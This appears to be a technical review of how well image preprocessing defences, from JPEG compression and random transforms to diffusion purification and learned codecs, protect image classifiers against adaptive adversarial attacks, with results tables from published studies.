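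| Attack | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Made without JPEG | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| Made through JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| Made through all four versions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

JPEG compression at quality 50 restored accuracy to 30.4% when the attacker had ignored compression, but to only 0.6% when the attacker had prepared for that quality. The noise prepared for JPEG was slightly smaller, with an average ℓ2 length of 2.13 compared with 2.24, so its shape rather than its size must explain why it survived compression better.

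With a budget of a single level, noise made through JPEG at quality 25 did much more harm after the defender compressed the images. The classifier was 62.2% accurate without compression, but only 12.9% accurate with compression at quality 25.

Rounding can explain why a change of one level is enough. At quality 25, the rounding step for the lowest-frequency coefficient is 32, and brightening a block by one level adds only 8. But in a real photograph, the coefficient can start anywhere between two rounding edges, so the nearest edge is at most 16 away. An attacker who can brighten or darken each block by one level can reach an edge in about half of them. The coefficient then jumps by 32, which changes the block's brightness by four levels after compression.

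Shin and Song also report that the combined attack, at a budget of 7/255, had a targeted success rate of 69.1%, which is 691 times that of an attack that ignores JPEG. The ratio is less informative than it sounds because the weaker attack succeeded on only 0.1% of the images.

Räber and colleagues used a smooth JPEG of this kind with 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images. A budget of 2/255 reduced a ResNet-50 to 1.44% accuracy. In their tests of an oblivious attacker, who had not prepared for compression, a budget eight times as large (16/255) still left the same type of network 49.48% accurate behind JPEG.

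### Coarse patterns

Dziugaite and colleagues suggested taking the DCT of adversarial images to test their idea that perturbations lie in directions that JPEG removes. Later experiments instead restricted perturbations to chosen frequencies and tested whether they still worked.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested the preprocessors from the four best defences in the 2017 NIPS contest: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and a median filter. They put each one in front of the same adversarially trained network. To restrict the perturbation's frequencies, they took the DCT of the whole perturbation and kept only the coefficients inside a mask. They crafted the attacks against the network without its preprocessor, as an oblivious attacker would.

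Sharma and colleagues found that restricting adversarial noise to the lowest frequencies worked much better against the defended models than leaving it unrestricted. One of their masks let the attacker use only 18.3% of the coefficients. These low-frequency perturbations fooled the network as often with the contest-winning denoiser as without it. The researchers concluded that the defences had relied on adversarial noise being high-frequency.

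A smaller search space might have made the attack easier whichever frequencies it contained, so they ran the same test with high, middle and randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always did best of the four. Against an undefended network, however, unrestricted noise worked better. This makes sense because an unrestricted attacker can use coarse patterns too, and has no reason to prefer them when nothing removes the fine ones. The advantage of low frequencies also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose 32-by-32 images hold too small a range of frequencies.

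These attacks had a budget of 16/255. People can see coarse noise of that size, although Sharma and colleagues describe unrestricted noise with the same budget as imperceptible. Their result shows that coarse noise within a conventional budget can pass through the preprocessors, but not that it would do so without a person noticing.

Coarse noise can be much fainter and still fool an ordinary classifier. Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to the lowest frequencies and measured how much noise it needed to fool a network on ImageNet. The noise is given here as the root-mean-square change, converted to levels out of 255.

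| Values the attacker can set | Typical change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (no restriction) | 1.3 levels | 100% |
| 2,352 | 2.1 levels | 100% |
| 588 | 3.2 levels | 95.5% |
| 147 | 3.2 levels | 56.0% |

The attack still succeeded on every image with only one sixty-fourth of the usual degrees of freedom, but the noise was about 1.6 times as strong. The paper describes all of these perturbations as imperceptible. The last row makes the attack look slightly better than it was, because the average noise size probably covers only the images on which the attack succeeded.

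They also attacked a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression at quality 75 and behind rounding to 3 bits, two of the transformations from the 2017 paper. The standard Boundary Attack, which tries random noise of all frequencies, made no progress in 30,000 queries. With low-frequency noise, it reduced the average perturbation to about 8 levels. The attacker did not need to know which transformation the defender was using, so a perturbation can be shaped to survive preprocessing just by avoiding fine detail.

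Some adversarial noise survives lossy processing even when it wasn't designed to. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on paper and photographed the prints with a phone. A large share of the photographs still fooled the classifier. So before most of these defences appeared, there was already reason to doubt that almost any image processing would destroy adversarial noise.

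### Noise at the edges of objects

The noise that gets through learned codecs can look different, because these codecs do not round a fixed set of waves. Räber and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to optimise noise through CRDR, a learned codec with an adjustable setting for how realistic its output looks. The noise followed the structure of the picture and mostly affected the edges of objects, and the attack had difficulty spreading it evenly over the image. At the more realistic setting, the attack could also change the texture that the codec generated.

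A plausible explanation is that a codec has to reproduce an object's outline fairly exactly but can fill in a lawn or a wall with its own texture. Changes to the outline would then survive compression, unlike changes to the lawn. If so, an attacker who adapts to the codec ends up with localised noise, whereas in the original argument for preprocessing, localisation was a reason to expect noise to disappear.

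The evidence for this is thin, because Räber and colleagues base the observation on a figure with a few example images and report no statistic. The observation is also a little surprising, because each PGD step moves pixels with weak gradients as far as pixels with strong ones. Comparing the average noise size near edges and away from them, over many images and for attacks with and without the codec, would show how general the pattern is.

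### How much preprocessing narrows the choice

Defenders can still reply that preprocessing limits the attacker. Every preprocessor that discards information removes some of the perturbations within the budget, and the attacker has to find one that survives and also fools the classifier. The preprocessor's value as a defence depends on how much harder this makes the attack.

A preprocessor's effect on small perturbations is better measured by the smallest budget at which the best available attack fools the model, compared for each image with and without the preprocessor, than by the number of patterns it removes. In the low-frequency experiment, the attacker lost 98.4% of the values but needed noise only 1.6 times as strong. If the ratio of the budget with the preprocessor to the budget without it is typically close to 1, the preprocessor has removed many perturbations that the attacker did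 not need.

As a rough comparison, the best attack in Shin and Song's tests with a budget of one level reduced accuracy to 1.6% on the undefended network and to 12.9% on the network behind JPEG at quality 25. Compression preserved about 11 percentage points of accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 10. At quality 50 and a budget of three levels, accuracy was 0.2% without compression and 0.6% with it, so compression gave almost no benefit.

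Narrowing could force attackers to use noise that people notice, a benefit that budgets do not capture. The coarse perturbations of Sharma and colleagues were visible at 16/255, so this may happen when the classifier is already hard to fool. Against ordinary classifiers, changes of two or three levels were enough to fool them. Researchers could test this by matching attacks on success rate rather than budget and asking people which images look altered.

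Simple preprocessing seems to greatly increase the number of queries a query-based attack needs, even when it does little to stop an attacker who can compute gradients. Without a defence, the low-frequency Boundary Attack needed a median of 1,128 queries to reduce its noise to about 8 levels. With JPEG or 3-bit rounding, the average noise fell to about that level only after 30,000 queries. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first is a median number of queries and the second is based on average noise.

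## Whether random preprocessing adds robustness

Many defenders add randomness because some perturbations survive any fixed preprocessor. The attacker then needs an image within the perturbation budget that the classifier gets wrong under most of the transformations the defender might draw.

Images that fool the classifier under every random draw are rarer than images that fool it under a single fixed transformation, because anything that fools every draw also fools each one. But the defence still fails if most photographs have at least one such image nearby. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and found such images for both random cropping and random resizing. Many researchers concluded that randomness at least forces attackers to do this averaging. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this conclusion in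 *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*.

### Attacks without averaging

The first defence tested rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Two attacks on it used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 8/255 and 50 gradient calculations per image. One attack took 10 steps and averaged the gradients from five rotations at each step. The other took 50 steps with one rotation at each. Both fooled the classifier on every image, and both reached a chosen wrong class 99.0% of the time.

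A long attack in effect averages over the random rotations. Over 50 steps, changes that help the attack under only a few rotations tend to cancel out, while changes that help under most rotations add up. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so the overall direction of a change depends on the sign that most rotations give. Explicitly averaging gradients over rotations is therefore needed only where most rotations give the wrong sign. Such cases evidently did little to protect the rotated images.

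Gao and colleagues then repeated five published attacks that had used averaging, this time with one draw per step and, in most cases, a smaller step size.

| Defence | Gradient calculations with averaging | Success | Gradient calculations without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
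| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the first two rows in the table are random preprocessors. Pruning acts inside the network, discontinuous activation is not random, and the last defence is a detector. The table also leaves out quilting and total variance minimisation. It therefore shows that some well-known random preprocessors were too weak to hinder an ordinary attack, which is narrower than the paper's claim about most random defences.

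Averaging did help the attack when the randomness was much stronger. When the defender added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to values on a 0-to-1 scale, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient calculations succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it.

### A model with two overlapping classes

Heavy randomness makes the classifier misread ordinary images, so defenders usually retrain it on processed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. They call a classifier F invariant if it gives the same answer whichever transformation is drawn, so that F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and transformation t. Any image that fools an invariant F also fools the defended model, so the preprocessing has no effect.

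Retraining teaches the classifier to ignore the transformation on ordinary images. A defender could still hope that the transformation erases the noise in adversarial images and so changes the classifier's answer on them. The argument from perfect invariance does not rule this out.

The paper illustrates the problem using an example in which each input is a single number. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier classifies each input by its sign. Let Φ(a) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a. The classifier is right on Φ(1), or 84.1%, of inputs. An attacker who can move each input by ε towards the other class reduces this to Φ(1 − ε).

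The defender now adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classes move to 0 and 2 and spread out, so Φ(a) becomes Φ′(a) = Φ(a/√(1 + σ²)). If the classifier still goes by the sign, its accuracy under attack is

½ [Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε)]

Setting ε to 0 gives the accuracy without an attack. Retraining moves the boundary from 0 to 1, halfway between the shifted classes, and accuracy under attack becomes Φ′(1 − ε).

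Finally, the defender can classify many noisy copies and take a majority vote. With σ = 1, an input at 0.3 lands on the positive side in 62% of draws, so a vote over 500 draws is almost certain to be positive. With enough votes, the defended classifier gives the same answers as the undefended one.

The percentages below are calculations from the paper's formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs | Correct under attack, out of those correct without attack |
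|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues use the measure of robustness in the last column, where noise appears to help but retraining removes the benefit. They prove that, in this model, robustness by that measure always falls as invariance rises.

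Measured over all inputs, the order is reversed, and the undefended classifier does better. It gets 841 of 1,000 inputs right, and 691 of them stay right under attack. With noise, it gets 711 right, and 609 stay right. The attack causes 102 errors instead of 150, but the noise has already reduced the number it gets right by 130. By this measure there is no trade-off, since greater invariance improves accuracy both with and without an attack.

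The denominator matters even more at ε = 1, the budget that Gao and colleagues use for the worked figures in their appendix. All four versions get exactly half of all inputs right under attack at this budget, yet the paper's measure gives 59.4% for the undefended classifier and 70.4% with noise (the appendix misprints the second figure as 67.7% in one place). The second figure is higher only because it is divided by a smaller number of correct answers. This fits the paper's conclusion that such defences appear robust because of the errors they introduce.

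However, the model leaves out the defenders' main argument, which is that an image can be perturbed in thousands of directions and the best one can change from one random draw to the next. The model's input is a single number, so the attacker always knows whether to raise or lower it.

### Retraining real classifiers

The same researchers measured how retraining affected CIFAR-10 networks, with Gaussian noise as the preprocessor and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker tried to make the networks assign every image to one chosen class, averaging over 20 draws of the noise at each of 100 steps.

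| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy after retraining | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Attack success before retraining | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after retraining | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

Before retraining, the attack never succeeded at a noise level of 0.50, but the network's accuracy was hardly better than guessing among ten classes, so its apparent resistance was worthless. Retraining made the network usable but also easier to attack.

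Even so, four out of five targeted attacks at the same noise level still failed against the retrained network, although some of those images may have been assigned to another wrong class. Gao and colleagues found that retraining had a much larger effect on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, where they applied up to six random transformations such as blurring and swirling. After retraining, accuracy on clean images was above 90% and the attack succeeded almost every time.

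### Barrage of Random Transforms

Those six transformations came from a larger defence, BaRT, which Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) described in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. BaRT combines 25 individually weak transformations. For each image, it picks several at random and applies them in random order with random settings. They reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. They had also tried to attack BaRT properly, by averaging over random draws and training small neural networks to imitate the transformations when calculating gradients (BPDA).

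To show that the randomness worked, they compared the directions of successive attack steps. Their measure is 1 when two steps lie along the same line and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.28 with no transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations of transformations. But poor gradients on the attacker's side would produce the same pattern.

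BaRT's reported robustness stood for three years, until Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the gradients used to attack it had been poor. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| How the attacker calculated gradients | Accuracy |
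|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Mostly through networks that imitate the transformations | 52.3% |
| As if every transformation were the identity | 36.5% |
| Exactly where possible, through imitating networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacking through the imitating networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations when calculating gradients. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, so the networks cannot imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. Errors also build up when an attacker calculates gradients through several imitations in a row. Räber and colleagues had found that an imitating network was the best substitute for JPEG, which works in small blocks.

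Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned the settings with an automated search. On Imagenette, the tuned defence had 89.0% accuracy without an attack, 85.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 70.8% under the usual averaging attack. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

That attack still averages over draws, but it averages the network's class scores before calculating the loss. If F_j is the average score for class j and y is the true class, the attacker raises

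max over j ≠ y of F_j − F_y

This makes the gradients vary less from draw to draw. The attacker also gives more weight to gradients through the network's skip connections, which carry information past some layers. Finally, the attack uses momentum, so each step includes part of the earlier ones and random errors tend to cancel. Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum and the ordinary loss, but only to 51% without momentum.

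All these tests used the same defence and budget, so most images must have had perturbations that fooled the classifier under most draws. The usual averaging attack had failed to find them.

The rebuilt BaRT kept 25.2% accuracy on a task where guessing would give 10%, so calling it "broken" goes a little too far. The 6.3% figure is for the tuned defence. On CIFAR-10, the new attack reduced the tuned defence's accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still lists BaRT among the few defences that withstand tailored attacks, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training without random preprocessing did better in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, with 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette.

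### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made random preprocessing part of a larger design, inspired by the small movements of the human eye. The defender reduces a 32-by-32 image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges these versions, and stacks them with the full-resolution one. Each version gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The network classifies the stack at once.

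The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, which attacks on the final output often fail to fool. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer or class can dominate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255.

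Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a jagged surface. When they fixed the random draws, most of the spikes disappeared. The randomness had obscured the slope but not removed the adversarial examples. They then strengthened their attack in stages, testing 100 images from each dataset.

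| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Randomness accounts for only part of the false robustness. Bypassing CrossMax removed 21 points on CIFAR-10, and averaging over random draws removed another five. The last row combines additional draws with other changes, so their separate effects are unknown.

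The first version of this attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but it exceeded the limit of 8 levels. It ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the result of the previous round instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of nearly 16 levels after two rounds and calculated that they could reach 160 after 20. Results from changes that large cannot refute a claim about changes of 8 levels. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table gives the corrected figures.

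Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under correctly limited attacks. This does not contradict the 13.8%, because the networks differ. He also showed a lecture audience two successful adversarial images. Choosing from a short list, most of the audience picked the same wrong class as the model. Some changes within 8 levels may therefore alter what people see in such small pictures, but two images are too few to tell how often.

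### Attackers who can only send queries

Randomness is more useful against attackers who cannot compute gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests BaRT against such attackers because of an earlier claim that randomisation is the most common reason their attacks fail. Label-only attacks work near the decision boundary and repeatedly check which side a test image is on. With a fixed preprocessor, one query is enough to tell. If a random preprocessor gives the right label in 55% of draws, the attacker needs nearly 400 queries to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

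Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing hinders an attacker who has few queries and knows little about the transformations. But the attacker may be able to identify the preprocessor and average over its random transformations on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of possible transformations. Taking a majority vote over several predictions also helps the attacker, because it removes most of the inconsistency that slowed the attack. Defenders who use a vote to recover accuracy on clean images therefore lose much of this protection.

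### Randomised smoothing

In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao's team names randomised smoothing as the one random preprocessing method that can protect against attackers with full knowledge. The defender trains the classifier on images with Gaussian noise, classifies many noisy copies of each input, and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority gives a provable limit on what an attacker can do.

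Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. Noise with standard deviation σ leaves a copy on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so the defender can work out the distance from the vote. For any given p, no other shape of boundary comes closer to the image in the vote's terms. Whatever the classifier, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

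therefore cannot change the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and p is the winning class's share, which must exceed one half. The result holds even if the attacker knows the network and the distribution of the noise. It guarantees that the label stays the same, which is only useful if the label was right to begin with.

In the model with two classes, an input at 0.3 gets p = 62% and R = 0.3, exactly its distance from the boundary. The vote adds no robustness in this model because the boundary is already as simple as possible. A neural network's boundary is far more irregular and can pass very close to an image. Voting over noise can move the boundary farther away.

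The guaranteed limits are small for large images. The defender must estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 1,000 out of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, R is then about 1.23. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, a change of that length alters each by 0.8 of a brightness level, a tenth of the usual budget of 8. A unanimous vote over 100,000 copies would raise R only to about 1.9.

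The noise also lowers accuracy. The ImageNet networks that Gao and colleagues used for smoothing classify 67% of noisy images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 57% at σ = 0.5, compared with 76% for an ordinary network on clean images. Smoothing works even though each noisy copy still contains the whole perturbation. The added noise is over 100 times as strong as the largest evenly spread change in the 1,000-copy example, and a perturbation that faint cannot change enough of the votes.

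## Whether generative reconstruction removes adapted perturbations

Randomised smoothing loses accuracy because the classifier has to recognise noisy images. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, may avoid much of this loss. A defender can add noise to an incoming image, use the model to restore it, and give the clean-looking result to the classifier.

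Generative reconstruction is the strongest surviving version of the idea that preprocessing erases small, local noise. JPEG compression only discards detail, but a generative model also adds plausible new detail, such as blades of grass on a lawn. A perturbation survives only if it influences what the model generates. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN used the same idea with much weaker generative models.

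### How DiffPure works

The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They describe adversarial perturbations as "small local structures" and expect added noise to smooth them away along with other local structure. The defence has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen level t*.
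2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level. At each step, the model estimates which way natural images lie, moves the picture slightly in that direction, and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, with no retraining.

If x′ is the incoming image and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noisy image is

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z

α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as t* rises. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1, whereas t* = 1 would leave almost pure noise. With the usual settings, α is then about 0.90 at t* = 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, so a perturbation of 8 levels seems far too weak to matter.

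However, anyone who knew the perturbation could still detect it easily in the noisy image by using all the pixels together. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 levels. This is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, which is only 43 levels. Adding noise therefore does not erase the perturbation, and the reverse process has to remove it. It can only do so if the model does not treat the perturbation as part of the picture.

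Nie and colleagues support their method with two theorems, but neither shows that it removes the perturbation. The first proves that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is true of any two distributions, even very different ones. The second gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The limit is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This usefully shows that a little noise does limited damage to the image, but because the limit is never smaller than the perturbation, it does not show that the perturbation has been removed.

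More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the content the classifier needs, so the defender has to choose t* by experiment. In the tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell.

### Getting gradients through the reverse process

DiffPure runs a large network about a hundred times for each image. Calculating a gradient through all those runs normally requires storing every intermediate result, so memory use grows with the number of runs. Earlier researchers therefore often used BPDA with the identity function instead.

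Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation from the end of the purification back to its start. This method stores almost nothing. The gradient is exact in theory, but the computer solves the equation only approximately, and the errors can make the gradient unreliable.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shortened version of the reverse process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker differentiates through a few large steps while the defender still runs the full process. The gradients are approximate, but they come from a process that does nearly the same thing as the full one.

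A third method, checkpointing, gives exact gradients. The attacker saves only the picture after each step and the random noise used, then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to recover the missing intermediate results. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps the graphics card's memory use constant. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) applied it to purifiers in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

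### DiffPure's accuracy under better attacks

The table shows how much the measured accuracy depends on these choices. Every row is for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a budget of 8/255. All the attacks averaged gradients over 20 random draws (EOT).

| Tested by | Attack | How the attacker calculated gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
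| Lee and Kim | BPDA | identity in place of the purifier | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps | shortened process | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | exact, by checkpointing | 41.76% |

With PGD, replacing the adjoint method with the shortened process lowered accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, so the attacks that used the adjoint method had used poor gradients. AutoAttack was much less effective than plain PGD with averaging when both used the shortened process.

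Du and colleagues also ran the shortened-process attack on their own 510 images and measured 50.59% accuracy, about nine points above their exact-gradient result. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar drop for a larger classifier, with DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original tests and 51.13% in Lee and Kim's.

Randomness explains much of the early overestimate. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that adds no fresh noise during the reverse process. That version was only 39.86% accurate under AutoAttack, and they suggested that randomness made the standard version more robust. Lee and Kim later used their stronger attack to compare two similar reverse processes, one random and one normally run without fresh noise. With about as much initial noise as in DiffPure, the random process was 44.77% accurate and the other was 37.15% accurate. With more initial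 noise, the two were about equal. Randomness had therefore hindered the older attack much more than the newer one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes concerns that randomness hides useful gradients in tests of these defences.

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is, because the classifier may get an attacked image right after one purification and wrong after the next. If a researcher stops at the first error and counts the attack as a success, some successes are due to chance. Du and colleagues avoided this by saving each attacked image, purifying it 50 times, and combining the classifier's outputs. When they did the same for images made with an earlier method, DiffAttack, they measured 61.57% accuracy, whereas the DiffAttack paper reported 46.88%.

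On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues measured 40.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim measured 38.71% with only 20 steps of PGD. Du and colleagues reduced accuracy to 22% with 50 steps and exact gradients. They tested only 100 images, so the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 31%, but even 31% is well below the earlier results.

DiffPure therefore does not remove most adapted perturbations at these budgets. It still does far better than JPEG compression, and none of these attacks brought it close to zero.

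### What the reconstruction has to replace

Rebuilding an image with a generative model does not by itself protect a classifier. Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier that uses an energy-based model, a network that scores each image by how unlikely it is. The purifier changes the input in 1,500 small, partly random steps towards more likely images. Its designers had reported 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA. Du and colleagues trained their own version with a smoother activation function to obtain useful gradients, and it was about as accurate under BPDA as the original. When they attacked it with exact gradients, its accuracy fell to 6.08%.

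Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, a diffusion purifier, provide better evidence on how purification works. GDMP guides the reverse process to keep the output image similar to the input. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with guidance based on two similarity measures and without guidance.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD through a shortened process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
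| Pixel-by-pixel similarity | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves accuracy on ordinary images because the reconstruction keeps more of their content. But staying close to an attacked image also helps an adapted perturbation survive. Accuracy under BPDA is nearly the same in all three rows, so BPDA does not reveal this effect.

The model also needs to be trained on the kind of picture it is restoring. Du and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier trained on photographs of food in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy on clean images was still 82.75%, but under PGD it fell to 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the same kind of purifier trained on CIFAR-10. A purifier trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures did about as well as the CIFAR-10 one, at 37.89%.

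Both experiments support a narrower form of the original premise. Reconstruction removes more of the attack when the model can depart from the incoming image and has learned to produce the right kind of detail.

### Realistic image codecs

Räber and colleagues studied the same idea with learned image codecs, which are much faster than diffusion models and easier to attack thoroughly. Processing 100 images took 1.5 seconds with one of these codecs and more than an hour with Lee and Kim's improved diffusion purifier. The codecs they tested are deterministic, so any protection they offer does not come from randomness.

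They distinguish two qualities of a reconstruction. Distortion is its distance from the original picture. Realism describes how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images, whether or not each one matches its original. Designers train a codec to minimise

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

where the rate is the size of the compressed file, and λ and β set how much the other two terms matter. A codec with a low β may return a blurred lawn, because blurring is a safe guess that keeps distortion low. With a high β, it fills in sharp but partly invented grass.

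CRDR has an adjustable β, so Räber and colleagues could change the realism of its reconstructions without changing the network. They put the codec in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with PGD, using the codec's gradients. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Codec | PGD steps | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 400 | 71.02 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
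| CRDR, low realism | 400 | 46.14 | 19.60 | 7.68 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| CRDR, high realism | 10 | 62.02 | 46.08 | 36.10 | 24.36 | 13.86 |
| CRDR, high realism | 50 | 62.02 | 38.08 | 23.30 | 10.86 | 4.06 |
| CRDR, high realism | 100 | 62.02 | 37.12 | 20.84 | 8.86 | 2.54 |
| CRDR, high realism | 200 | 62.02 | 36.70 | 19.94 | 7.46 | 1.84 |
| CRDR, high realism | 400 | 62.02 | 36.92 | 19.22 | 6.46 | 1.30 |

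At 4/255 and 400 steps, accuracy was 0.26% with JPEG, 7.68% with CRDR at low realism and 19.22% with CRDR at high realism. Part of the gap between the two CRDR settings arises because the low-realism version misclassifies many more clean images. The low-realism version kept 17% of its clean accuracy and the high-realism version kept 31%. The benefit of realism is smaller by this measure but still substantial.

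Other codecs show the same pattern. At 4/255, the best attack left 0.98% accuracy with Hyperprior and 11.83% with HiFiC, its more realistic counterpart. Increasing MRIC's adjustable realism raised accuracy from 26.68% to 39.00%, although Räber and colleagues attacked MRIC for only ten steps.

### Whether the robustness is inherent

Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions "seem to offer inherent robustness" because they keep images close to natural ones while discarding the attacker's noise. They argue that poor gradients do not explain the difference in robustness between high- and low-realism reconstructions. Their results support the second claim better than the first.

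One reason for caution is that the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-50 classified about 80% of them correctly without a codec, and CRDR at high realism lowered that figure by about 18 percentage points.

The result also depends heavily on the number of attack steps. At 4/255, accuracy with high realism fell from 36.10% at 10 steps to 23.30% at 50, then more slowly to 20.84% at 100 and 19.22% at 400. The 10-step default used in most of the study's tests therefore made the defence look almost twice as strong as it was. The slow decline at the end suggests that this particular attack was near its limit at 4/255, and at 2/255 accuracy hardly changed after 100 steps. At 8/255, accuracy still fell by about an eighth between 200 and 400 steps.

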